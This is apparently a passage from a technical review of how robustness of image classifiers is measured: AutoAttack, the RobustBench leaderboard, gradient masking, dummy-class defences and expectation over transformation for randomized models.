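Al-Najjar and Jelasity's measurements suggest that one attack may be enough for such models. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, targeted APGD alone left the WideResNet with 67.29% accuracy, so adding cross-entropy APGD brought no improvement. Their own untargeted attack, which starts with a few steps away from a low-scoring class and then uses the ordinary DLR loss, left 67.44% in 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 seconds for targeted APGD. It was within 0.2 points of targeted APGD in 11 of their 12 test cases and 0.7 points worse in the other. All 12 used WideResNets already known to be robust, so the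 results don't show how the attack would perform on a defence with masked gradients.

The recommendation works only if evaluators suspect gradient masking before they run the attack that is best at revealing it. Researchers who propose a new defence usually believe that it works. If they run only the two APGD attacks on a model like k-winners-take-all, they get a plausible robust accuracy of 24.4% and don't learn that a black-box attack would lower it by 11 percentage points. The shorter ensemble would also do badly on MNIST, which Melis and colleagues did not test. On one MNIST network in the 2020 evaluation, robust accuracy was 93.56% under the better of the two APGD attacks and 88.00% under Square Attack.

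FAB is easier to leave out. It took 29% of the running time on the WideResNet, broke at most one additional image on any of the ordinary models and did not help on k-winners-take-all. Still, it was the strongest single attack on five CIFAR-10 networks in the 2020 evaluation, including both bilateral networks, where it beat targeted APGD by 2.4 and 0.6 points. These defences were unusual, so FAB may still be useful against a new defence that is also unusual.

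The shorter ensemble makes sense during development, when researchers compare many versions of a model and need only a rough figure. The case for running all four attacks is stronger for a published result. On the WideResNet, the full ensemble took about 32 more minutes of GPU time per 1,000 images, which is small compared with the risk of publishing a figure 10 points too high. Its results are also directly comparable with the AutoAttack figures in other papers.

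## Where the standard version still overestimates robustness

Croce and Hein intended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack, because it did well on every model they tried, without tuning and with moderate computation. Such a test can show that a defence is weak, but high accuracy under it only means that the defence is worth attacking more carefully. In practice, many papers treat accuracy under AutoAttack as the robust accuracy itself, largely because of RobustBench.

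### How AutoAttack became the default

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes public leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with fixed norms and radii. A new entry needs a public paper and a trained model. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, so the robustness figure doesn't depend on how well a defence's developers attacked their own work.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack because it combines white-box and black-box attacks, needs no tuning and had lowered almost all published robustness figures. The benchmark's maintainers said they would replace it if another standardized attack consistently did better on many models with similar computation. An earlier site, RobustML, required no baseline attack and relied on outside researchers to submit evaluations, which they did too rarely to keep it current.

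RobustBench excludes three kinds of model.

- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, for example because they round pixel values to a few levels. Gradient-based attacks cannot make progress on them, and black-box attacks are usually weaker. A smooth approximation like the one Athalye and colleagues used can get round this, but the right one differs from model to model.
- **Models with random outputs.** Averaging the gradient over many draws often works, but not always. The prediction for the same image can also change between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
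- **Models that run an optimisation loop at inference**, for example to clean up the image before classifying it. Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive, and successful attacks usually need losses designed by hand.

Croce and colleagues argue that these defences often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They accept that excluding them may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift the exclusions once a reliable standard test exists. The exclusions also make AutoAttack look more reliable, since its good record on RobustBench comes from models selected partly because it should work on them.

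### The automatic checks

In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to AutoAttack for cases where the standard version might be unsuitable or insufficient. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, four checks run on the first batch of images before any attack starts, one runs inside APGD, and one runs after the last attack.

To detect random outputs, the code passes the same images through the model several times and compares the results. If they differ, the user should switch to the rand version. The code skips this check if the user has already chosen the rand version.

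AutoAttack can overestimate robustness when a model returns probabilities instead of logits. In single precision, softmax turns the logits (600, 400, 100, 0) from the earlier example into exactly (1, 0, 0, 0), so the DLR loss is −1 and its gradient is zero. Square Attack also fails, because small changes to the image leave all four outputs the same. If every output lies between 0 and 1 and the outputs for each image add up to 1, the model is probably returning probabilities, and the user should remove the final softmax.

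The standard version can overestimate the robustness of models that run an optimisation at inference. An ordinary classifier doesn't compute gradients to make a prediction, so the code checks for gradient computations while the model classifies a batch and warns that AutoAttack may be insufficient if it finds any. The user then needs an adaptive attack. This check does not work for TensorFlow models.

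The standard version targets nine wrong classes, so it needs a dataset with at least ten classes. With six classes, the user has to reduce the number of targets to five. With fewer than four, the user also has to replace the targeted DLR loss. Checking the number of classes identifies an unsuitable configuration but gives no information about the model's gradients.

APGD's file, *apgd eval*, imports a check for images whose gradient is zero at every pixel. The remedies are a smooth approximation or an attack that needs no gradients. The check does not detect gradients that are misleading but not exactly zero.

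The code warns the user if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images) after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The user should then run Square Attack with more queries and restarts, or design an adaptive attack.

Croce and colleagues based this last check on the k-winners-take-all model of Xiao and colleagues. When they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, the model's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The check would very probably also flag most of the MNIST networks in the 2020 evaluation, where Square Attack clearly beat each gradient-based attack. The check can't work if the evaluator leaves out Square Attack to save time.

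These checks only print warnings. The run continues and the final figure stays the same, so readers of a paper learn about a warning only if its authors mention it.

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a framework that screens models for gradient masking before the main evaluation. One test compares white-box and black-box attacks, with a threshold of 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points of accuracy, the test is much less sensitive than AutoAttack's and would miss the k-winners-take-all model, on which Square Attack alone beat the best gradient-based attack by about 12 points. The framework's other tests might catch this model, but its evaluation used ten RobustBench models, which had already met that benchmark's restrictions.

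### Attacks that do better

Designing an adaptive attack by hand takes skill and time, and several tools automate part of the work. Adaptive AutoAttack (2021), for example, searches through combinations of building blocks for an attack that suits the defence. Its developers tested it on 24 defences. On 10 of them, it produced 3.0% to 50.8% additional adversarial examples compared with AutoAttack, and on the others it was about as strong or stronger. They did not claim to have automated the whole job, since finding a new kind of attack still takes human creativity.

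Adaptive Auto Attack, from 2022, is a different tool despite the similar name. Its developers reported lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on nearly 50 models, with about a tenth of the iterations. AutoAE, also from 2022, builds its ensemble automatically by repeatedly adding the attack and number of iterations that give the most improvement per unit of added computation.

These results support two criticisms of AutoAttack. It misses some adversarial examples, which matters most for unusual defences, and it uses more computation than necessary, even where its robust accuracy estimate is accurate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) mainly supports the second criticism. Its attack, BETA, reaches about the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack with a standard optimiser and without multiple restarts or an adaptive step size.

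An attack can look stronger simply by using more computation. For a fair comparison, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench, a benchmark that gives every gradient-based attack the same budget of forward and backward passes. It compares the size of the changes each attack needs with the smallest found by any tested attack. Each attack gets a score per model, and its overall score is the average of these.

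AttackBench has the same limitation as AutoAttack, but in scoring attacks rather than models. Its reference is the combined result of all the tested attacks, so if they all miss the same adversarial examples, their scores are too high. This is most likely when a defence makes every standard attack optimise the wrong objective.

### A defence with dummy classes

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacks a defence of this kind. The defence adds a second, "dummy" version of every class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 logits instead of 10. The network is trained to put unaltered pictures of cats in the cat class and adversarial ones in the dummy cat class. At inference, it reports "cat" for either class.

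An ordinary attack is designed to raise any other logit above the logit for cat. The dummy cat's logit is the easiest to raise, because the network has learned to assign attacked images to that class. In the invented example below, the attack achieves its goal in the second row, but the model's answer doesn't change.

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 6 | 3 | 1 | Cat |
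| After an ordinary attack | 2 | 5 | 3 | Cat |
| After an attack on both cat classes | 2 | 3 | 4 | Dog |

An input is a real adversarial example only if the logit of another class exceeds both the cat logit and the dummy cat logit. If the evaluator counted dummy cat as an error, the measured robustness would be too low instead of too high. The standard version overestimates robustness because the attack targets one of the 20 classes, while the score depends on the model's final answer.

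DAWA increases the cross-entropy loss for both the true class and its dummy class, and adjusts the weight of each during the attack. It also rescales the logits as the MIFPE loss does. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, a leading dummy-class defence had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack but only 29.52% under DAWA. The latter is well below the 44.04% that the network of Mądry and colleagues has under AutoAttack.

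Yu and colleagues give a more detailed comparison for a version that adds dummy classes to PGD adversarial training.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.72% |
| MIFPE | 63.10% |
| PGD | 60.64% |
| AutoAttack | 56.80% |
| DAWA, 100 iterations | 35.60% |
| DAWA with targeted runs, 1,000 iterations | 26.42% |

The new objective explains most of DAWA's advantage. MIFPE, which comes close to AutoAttack on many ordinary networks, does worse than PGD here, so rescaling the logits is not enough. DAWA with 100 iterations beats AutoAttack by 21 points, so more computation does not explain the advantage either.

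The checks that AutoAttack runs before its attacks look for known causes of failure. Dummy classes are a new cause and should not trigger them. A model with dummy classes is deterministic, returns logits, has enough classes and needs no optimisation at inference.

### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it misclassified more than a quarter of the test images under attack. It classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The network is a large WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its robust accuracy is 14 points above that of Carmon and colleagues' network, which ranked first among the CIFAR-10 networks at this radius in the 2020 evaluation. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024.

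RobustBench reports each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy from any known evaluation, and ranks models by the lowest figure. The list has 98 entries, not counting an undefended network included for comparison. For 16 of them, another evaluation gave a lower figure than AutoAttack did.

In 11 of these 16 cases, the original papers had added a second attack called MultiTargeted, which lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. AutoAttack therefore appears to be nearly as strong as the best available attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Similarly, another attack lowered the robust accuracy of the best such network on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 only from 42.67% to 42.66%.

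The other five cases are less reassuring. MixedNUTS, which combines an accurate network with a robust one, lost 0.37 points in its authors' adaptive evaluation. The k-winners-take-all model lost 11.1 points. The remaining three, and a similar entry on the CIFAR-100 list, each added a new component to an already robust network. The table compares these four with the original networks.

| Added component | Dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
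|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, all four additions seem to make the network more robust, by 1 to 5 points. Under stronger attacks, all four networks do worse than the originals. The smallest differences, 0.4 and 0.6 points, are weak evidence that the component does harm, because researchers may not have attacked the original networks as carefully. Still, an overestimate of 2 or 3 points was enough to create the apparent improvements. A MeanSparse network would lead the CIFAR-10 list if networks were ranked by AutoAttack alone.

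MeanSparse replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself. Small changes to those values then have no effect, so the gradient through them is zero. A stronger attack kept AutoAttack's two APGD attacks but computed the gradients using a smooth approximation of MeanSparse. The same technique broke thermometer encoding in 2018.

One defence adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing network. Attackers ran APGD on the original network without the block, then tested the resulting images on the defended one. Combined with AutoAttack, this lowered robust accuracy by 7 points. The test is easy to run whenever a defence builds on an existing network, but AutoAttack doesn't include it because it is given only the finished model.

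RobustBench marks the AutoAttack evaluations of the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all models as potentially unreliable, but not those of the MeanSparse models. The warnings are therefore useful, but a figure without one may still be inaccurate.

The "best known" column is also incomplete. For the feature scattering network, it repeats AutoAttack's 36.64%, although Ma and colleagues had reached 36.25% with their modified ensemble. The list may also lack a stronger evaluation for the 82 entries with identical figures in both columns.

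### Overfitting to a fixed test

Anyone who develops a defence can run AutoAttack as often as they like before publishing. They try many versions of the defence and keep the one with the highest score. That score is the true robust accuracy plus the share of images on which AutoAttack misses an adversarial example, so choosing the highest score favours versions that are more robust and also versions on which AutoAttack misses more.

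For example, suppose a team trains 100 versions of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%. AutoAttack overestimates their robust accuracy by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the best version should score about 55.5%. Even an honest team would then report an improvement of about 2.5 points over a typical version, although all 100 are equally robust.

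An adaptive attack is harder to overfit because the attacker designs it after seeing the finished defence, which is why Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations. RobustBench's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

The advantage of a fixed test like AutoAttack is that every model faces the same four attacks with the same budget, which makes results comparable. An adaptive evaluation's result depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so a defence with 55% robust accuracy after a week of expert work may be more robust than one with 60% after an afternoon's work by its own authors. Better adaptive attacks later broke several defences that their authors had tested adaptively.

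Attacks can also overfit to the models used to test them. Researchers often test new attacks on the same two adversarially trained networks, one by Mądry and colleagues and the other by the developers of TRADES. Croce and colleagues found that the best and second-best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues differed by only 0.03 points. A new attack that does better by such a small margin may just suit that network, and a large collection of models provides a broader test.

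The leaderboard figures suggest that both sides are right about different models. AutoAttack is a good way to compare networks that differ mainly in their training data, size or form of adversarial training, because stronger attacks barely change their measured robustness. It is a poor basis for claims about a new component or a new way of producing the answer, because its overestimate of robustness can easily be larger than the claimed improvement. Those evaluations need an attack designed for the new component or method.

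### Still the default

AutoAttack remained the usual reference point in 2026. Yu and colleagues, whose DAWA attack exposed one of AutoAttack's failures, write that it quickly became the de facto gold standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, describes it as RobustBench's standard tool.

Some researchers change AutoAttack's settings, which weakens the argument that it makes results comparable. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and reduces the number of attack steps from 100 to 40. It justifies the shorter runs by noting that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and that more steps rarely break the others. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The baseline models went through the same shortened test, so comparisons within the paper are still fair. But its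 results can't be compared fairly with the leaderboard, because the difference is nearly as large as the 0.61 points separating the first two entries.

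## Attacking a model whose output is random

RobustBench leaves out models with random outputs partly because the usual definition of robust accuracy does not fit them. If a model rotates each image by a random angle before classifying it, it can label the same altered picture of a cat "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next. There is then no fixed answer to whether that picture is an adversarial example.

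Write the model's output as f(x, θ), where x is the image and θ is a draw, meaning one sample of the model's internal randomness, such as an angle, a mask or a noise vector. The model takes a fresh draw every time it runs. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network, the defence and the distribution of θ, but not the draw that the model will use. (An attacker who knew the draw would face an ordinary deterministic model.) The attacker must therefore pick an altered image z before the draw happens, and what matters is the probability that the model still gets it right:

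$$p(z) = \Pr_{\theta}\big[\,f(z,\theta)\text{ predicts the correct class } y\,\big].$$

For a deterministic model, p(z) is always 0 or 1, but for a random model it can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the attacker tries to lower it.

### Three quantities with one name

Papers turn p(z) into a "robust accuracy" in different ways.

- **One fresh draw.** The model answers once. The score for an image is p(z), and robust accuracy is the average of these over the test set.
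- **A vote or an average.** The model runs many times and returns the most common class, or averages its logits and returns the highest. An image counts as robust if this combined answer is right.
- **Every one of n draws.** An image counts as robust only if the model is right n times out of n, which happens with probability p(z) to the power n.

The table shows how far apart these can be when there are only two classes.

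| p(z) | One draw | Vote over 101 draws | All of 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 2% | 0.01% |

If p(z) were 0.6 on every test image, three papers could report robust accuracies of 60%, 98% and 0.6% for the same model and the same altered images. The 60% figure suits a model that answers once, and the 98% figure suits a system that actually votes. The 0.6% figure is the strictest and suits a setting where the attacker can resubmit the same image until the model misclassifies it, as someone might with an upload filter.

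### What the attacker should maximise

Against a model that answers once, the attacker wants p(z) as low as possible. In practice, the attack raises the average loss over draws, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose image A has a loss of 30 on one draw in ten and 0.1 on the others, while image B has a loss of 1.5 on every draw. A has the higher average, 3.09 against 1.5, but it fools the model on only one draw in ten. With B, the model gives the correct class a probability of 22% on each draw, so B may well fool it every time.

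Small reductions in p(z) don't change the result of a vote until another class overtakes the correct one. With more than two classes, the attacker should therefore aim at one rival class. The vote is still right if the correct class gets 30% of the draws and seven other classes get 10% each, but it is wrong if the correct class gets 45% and a single rival gets 55%, even though p(z) is higher in the second case.

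If a model averages its logits over random draws, the attack should maximize the loss of the averaged logits rather than the average of the losses. Because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, the average of the losses is always at least as high as the loss of the averaged logits. An attack may raise the average by greatly increasing the loss on a few draws without changing the model's combined prediction.

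When the model must be right on every one of n draws, the attack succeeds if a single draw is wrong. If the attacker has to submit the same image each time and the draws are independent, the best image is again the one with the lowest p(z), but here even a small reduction helps the attacker. Lowering p(z) from 1 to 0.9 cuts the ten-draw score from 100% to 35%, though it would not change the result of a vote over many draws.

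### Averaging the gradient

The average loss over draws is

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(f(x,\theta),y)\big] = \int L(f(x,\theta),y)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where q is the distribution of the draws. Since q does not depend on the image, the attacker can differentiate inside the integral:

$$\nabla J(x) = \int \nabla_x L(f(x,\theta),y)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x,\theta),y)\big].$$

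The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network, but anyone can estimate it by taking m draws, computing an ordinary gradient for each and averaging them:

$$\hat g_m = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f(x,\theta_j),y).$$

This is expectation over transformation, or EOT. PGD and APGD then use the average where they would otherwise use a single gradient.

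EOT uses the average of the gradients over random draws as the gradient of the average loss, which requires the loss on each draw to change smoothly with the image. Suppose a model adds random noise and then rounds every pixel to black or white. On any one draw, a tiny change to the image almost never flips a pixel, so the gradient is zero, and so is the average over many draws. The average loss does change with the image, because a slightly brighter pixel comes out white slightly more often, but EOT still estimates its gradient as zero. The attacker would also need a smooth approximation of the rounding, as with thermometer encoding.

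### What m draws buy

A single-draw gradient is right on average but noisy. If one of its components has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average over m independent draws has the same mean and a standard deviation of σ/√m. Under the l-infinity norm the attack uses only the sign of each component, and with roughly normal errors the sign is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|\sqrt m}{\sigma}\right),$$

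where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

A gradient component may have a mean of only 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each draw takes one forward and one backward pass, so an attack that uses m draws at each of 100 iterations takes about 200m passes.

| Draws per gradient (m) | Standard deviation of the average | Probability of the right sign | Passes for 100 iterations |
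|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 200 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 20,000 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 80,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Getting this component's sign right 95% of the time would take about 270 draws, or 54,000 passes for one run on one image.

An attack can still work with many wrong signs. If all 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 gradient were like this one, a single draw would give about 1,660 right signs and 1,410 wrong ones, and an average over 20 draws would give about 2,070 right and 1,010 wrong. A step using either set of signs would tend to raise the average loss, but the step based on 20 draws would raise it about four times as much. Averaging matters less when the noise is weaker relative to the mean. With a mean of 0.5, one draw gives the right sign 69% of the time.

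The attacker can also use 20 draws for 20 small steps instead of averaging them to choose one step. If the gradient barely changes over those steps and the pixel doesn't reach the end of its range, the pixel ends up on the correct side of its starting value with a probability of about 0.55, on the wrong side with 0.28 and back where it started with 0.17. Averaging first gives 0.67 for the correct side and 0.33 for the wrong one. The correct side is about twice as likely as the wrong one with both methods, so taking small steps achieves most of the effect of averaging, which matters when a defence seems to need EOT.

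### The 2020 protocol

Croce and Hein tested random models as well as the 49 deterministic ones, and changed most of the ensemble to do so.

They ran both APGD attacks once each with untargeted losses, averaging 20 gradients at the same point for every step. They left out FAB because it returns points on or very near the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the model can undo the change. A point exactly on the boundary might fool the model on only half of the random draws.

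Because the model's output is random, a single comparison of scores could favour a square that had no effect. They therefore changed Square Attack to accept a square only if it lowered the target loss on average over 20 forward passes. To limit computation, they reduced the number of iterations from 5,000 to 1,000, which still requires 20,000 forward passes for an image on which the attack fails.

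To compute the score, they had the model classify each attack's altered images five times and took the mean accuracy. This estimates the model's accuracy when it classifies each image once with new randomness. To combine the attacks, they used the altered version of each image that the model misclassified most often in the five runs. The reported standard deviations measure how much the score varies when the model classifies the same altered images again, but not how much it varies when the attack is run again.

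### The rand version

The released rand version of AutoAttack does less than this. It runs untargeted APGD with cross-entropy and untargeted APGD with DLR, each without restarts and with 20 draws per gradient. These settings come from Croce and Hein's documentation, and the code matches it.

| | 2020 protocol | rand version |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy and DLR | One run each, 20 draws per gradient | The same |
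| FAB | Left out | Left out |
| Square Attack | 1,000 iterations of 20 passes | Left out |
| Evaluations behind the score | 5 | 1 |
| Passes for an image that survives | About 28,000 | About 8,000 |

The rand version therefore needs slightly fewer passes than the standard version's 9,700, but both of its attacks depend on gradients. If a random model also masks its gradients, the rand version is unlikely to reveal the masking. The automatic warning that compares Square Attack with the gradient-based attacks can't detect it either, because Square Attack never runs. Scoring is another difference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the code, attribute AutoAttack's poor performance on random models to its use of a single evaluation to judge each altered image.

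The code also differs from what a reader of the EOT formula might expect, because APGD averages only the gradient over the 20 draws. The loss it records at each iteration comes from the last draw alone. APGD uses that loss to decide when to halve the step size and which point is the best so far.

This could weaken the attack on a very noisy model. APGD halves its step size unless more than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss. If the loss varies much more between draws than it improves from one step to the next, the recorded loss rises only about half the time, whether or not the attack is making progress. The step size would then shrink at nearly every checkpoint, from 2ε down to ε/128. After each halving, the search would restart from the point with the highest recorded loss, but that loss could be high by chance, so the point need not be the most damaging one. This is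 an inference from the code, and the effect should be small on a model with little noise. The code already computes all 20 losses, so recording their average would avoid the problem without running the model again.

### Nine results on random models

Croce and Hein report nine results on CIFAR-10, which come from three papers.

Wang and colleagues (2019) combined five residual networks that add noise to their internal values. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues (2019), deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest before classifying it. JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), is a classifier trained to model the images as well as their classes, and it can move an image towards more probable ones in small random steps before classifying it. The number in JEM-0, JEM-1 or JEM-10 is the number of steps.

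| Model | Radius | Unaltered images | Published figure | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Square Attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8/255 | 82.39% | 51.48% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 78.61% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.9% | 52.8% | 30.1% | 31.9% | – | 26.3% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 87.2% | 40.8% | 21.5% | 24.3% | – | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 11.69% | 15.88% | 79.32% | 9.92% |
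| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 9.15% | 13.85% | 79.25% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 7.19% | 12.63% | 73.12% | 6.36% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 91.03% | 72.6% | 49.10% | 52.55% | 89.32% | 47.97% |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 92.34% | 67.1% | 46.08% | 49.71% | 90.17% | 45.49% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 92.82% | 50.8% | 42.98% | 47.74% | 89.52% | 42.55% |

All nine figures fell, seven of them by more than 10 points and three by more than 25. The published JEM figures are estimates that Croce and Hein extrapolated from Grathwohl and colleagues' tables, which had no values at these exact radii. The ME-Net figures come from only 1,000 test images because that defence takes a lot of computation to run.

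ME-Net's result is similar to that of thermometer encoding. With adversarial training, ME-Net scored 26.3%, well below the 44.04% of the network of Mądry and colleagues, which uses adversarial training alone. The networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the random reconstruction, but it gives no reason to think the reconstruction helped.

Cross-entropy beat DLR on every row, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. On deterministic models DLR usually wins, but in its targeted form, which Croce and Hein did not use here. The result fits cross-entropy's tendency, described earlier, to keep lowering the model's confidence in the correct class.

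Square Attack contributed little. On the model of Wang and colleagues, it left accuracy within four points of accuracy on unaltered images, and it was almost as ineffective on JEM. Dropping it from the rand version would probably not weaken the attack on models like these, but none of them is a random model with gradients that mislead APGD, which is where Square Attack would matter.

The nine results are weaker evidence for EOT than they appear, because only those in the first three rows used it. Croce and Hein found that randomness had little influence on JEM-0, so they attacked it as a deterministic model, with five restarts and no averaging. They then tested the same altered images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. An attack aimed directly at those two models might lower their accuracy further.

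In the published figures at 8/255, ten refinement steps raised JEM's robust accuracy from 19.8% to 47.6%, a gain of 28 points. Under the attack that ignored the refinement, the gain was less than 4 points. Most of the apparent benefit of the random steps therefore came from a weaker attack on the models that used them.

### Does random preprocessing protect at all?

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) questions whether defences that randomly transform the image protect a model at all. It argues that most such defences are not random enough to stop an ordinary attack, and that the rest lose their protection as the model learns to handle the randomness.

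They began with a model that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. On 1,000 ImageNet images at a radius of 8/255, they allowed 50 gradient computations per image. PGD with 10 steps and 5 random draws per step succeeded on every image, and so did PGD with 50 steps and one draw per step. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong class, both versions succeeded on 99.0% of the images.

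They then attacked five defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaged gradients, this time without averaging. To compensate, they changed the number of steps and mostly made the steps smaller.

| Defence | Gradient computations with averaging | Success | Gradient computations without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
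| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly dropping activations (Dhillon and colleagues) | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| A statistical test for altered images (Roth and colleagues) | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Gao and colleagues attribute this to implicit averaging over iterations, as in the example of 20 small steps. The table shows that these defences can be broken without EOT, but not that EOT wastes computation, because the earlier researchers wanted to break the defences and had no reason to limit computation. The defence in the fourth row, k-winners-take-all, is deterministic, so averaging there presumably smoothed a jagged loss surface instead of a random output.

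EOT helped when the noise was strong enough. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet models that use randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image. Other researchers had developed this method to prove robustness mathematically. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for more steps. At 0.5, which is 16 times the attack's radius, EOT was better. With 1,000 gradient computations in total, 100 steps with 10 draws each produced the chosen wrong class on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. They scored these attacks by a majority vote over 500 predictions.

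Such strong noise also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, so developers of a defence train the model on noisy images until its accuracy recovers. The second argument is that this training weakens the defence. If a model gave the same answer whatever the random draw, the defence would not change its output and so could not protect it. Gao and colleagues call this consistency invariance, and prove in a simple setting that the defence adds less robustness as invariance rises.

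Their setting has two equally common classes, labelled −1 and +1, and a single input x drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the label. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker may move x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ² to x before classification, which shifts the inputs as well as spreading them out. Developers can then retrain the classifier, which moves its threshold from 0 to 1, and then add a vote over many draws, which removes the effect of the noise. The table shows the results of their formulas for σ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

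| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random shift, retrained, with a vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column shows robust accuracy in Gao and colleagues' sense. As their theorem predicts, it rises when the defence first disturbs the model and falls back as retraining and voting restore the model's accuracy. The middle column shows accuracy under attack over all inputs, which is how AutoAttack measures it, and this is never higher with the defence than without it. The random shift seems to protect the model because it causes errors before any attack, and the last column leaves out the inputs with those errors. Gao and colleagues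 similarly conclude that the observed robustness results from errors the defence itself introduces.

The experiments are stronger evidence, because one-dimensional inputs are very different from photographs. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that chains together several random transformations. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, while the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, forcing a chosen wrong class was almost impossible before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards. The success rates exclude images that already met the attack's goal, which are the images the model already misclassified when the goal is any wrong answer.

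They say randomness is still useful in two settings. It hinders an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can make only a few queries, and randomized smoothing can still prove that a particular prediction is robust. For an attacker with full knowledge, they recommend tuning a standard attack before adding EOT, because starting with EOT can give the impression that only a sophisticated attacker could break the defence.

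The argument is less certain beyond these cases. Gao and colleagues used at most 6 of BaRT's 25 transformations in this experiment. Their networks had ordinary training, so the results don't show whether randomness makes an adversarially trained network more robust. They also did not test purifiers that use diffusion models, and wrote that understanding the robustness of one such defence would take substantial effort because it is complex and requires a lot of computation.

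## How the score of a random model goes wrong

AutoAttack checks whether an attack has succeeded by running the model once on the altered image. One run is enough for a deterministic model, because a second run would give the same answer. A random model, however, may answer wrongly on one run and correctly on the next. AutoAttack still uses the single answer to determine whether to keep attacking the image and which altered version to save.

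### One draw decides

Both the standard and rand versions of AutoAttack check the model's prediction on the original image, then on the result of each attack. At the first wrong prediction, the code saves the misclassified image and skips the remaining attacks. If the model classifies an altered image correctly, the code discards it and starts the next attack from the original. If every prediction is correct, the code saves the original.

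The attacks also rely internally on single draws of the model's output. APGD returns a misclassified point even if the model misclassified it only by chance, and Square Attack stops at the first misclassification.

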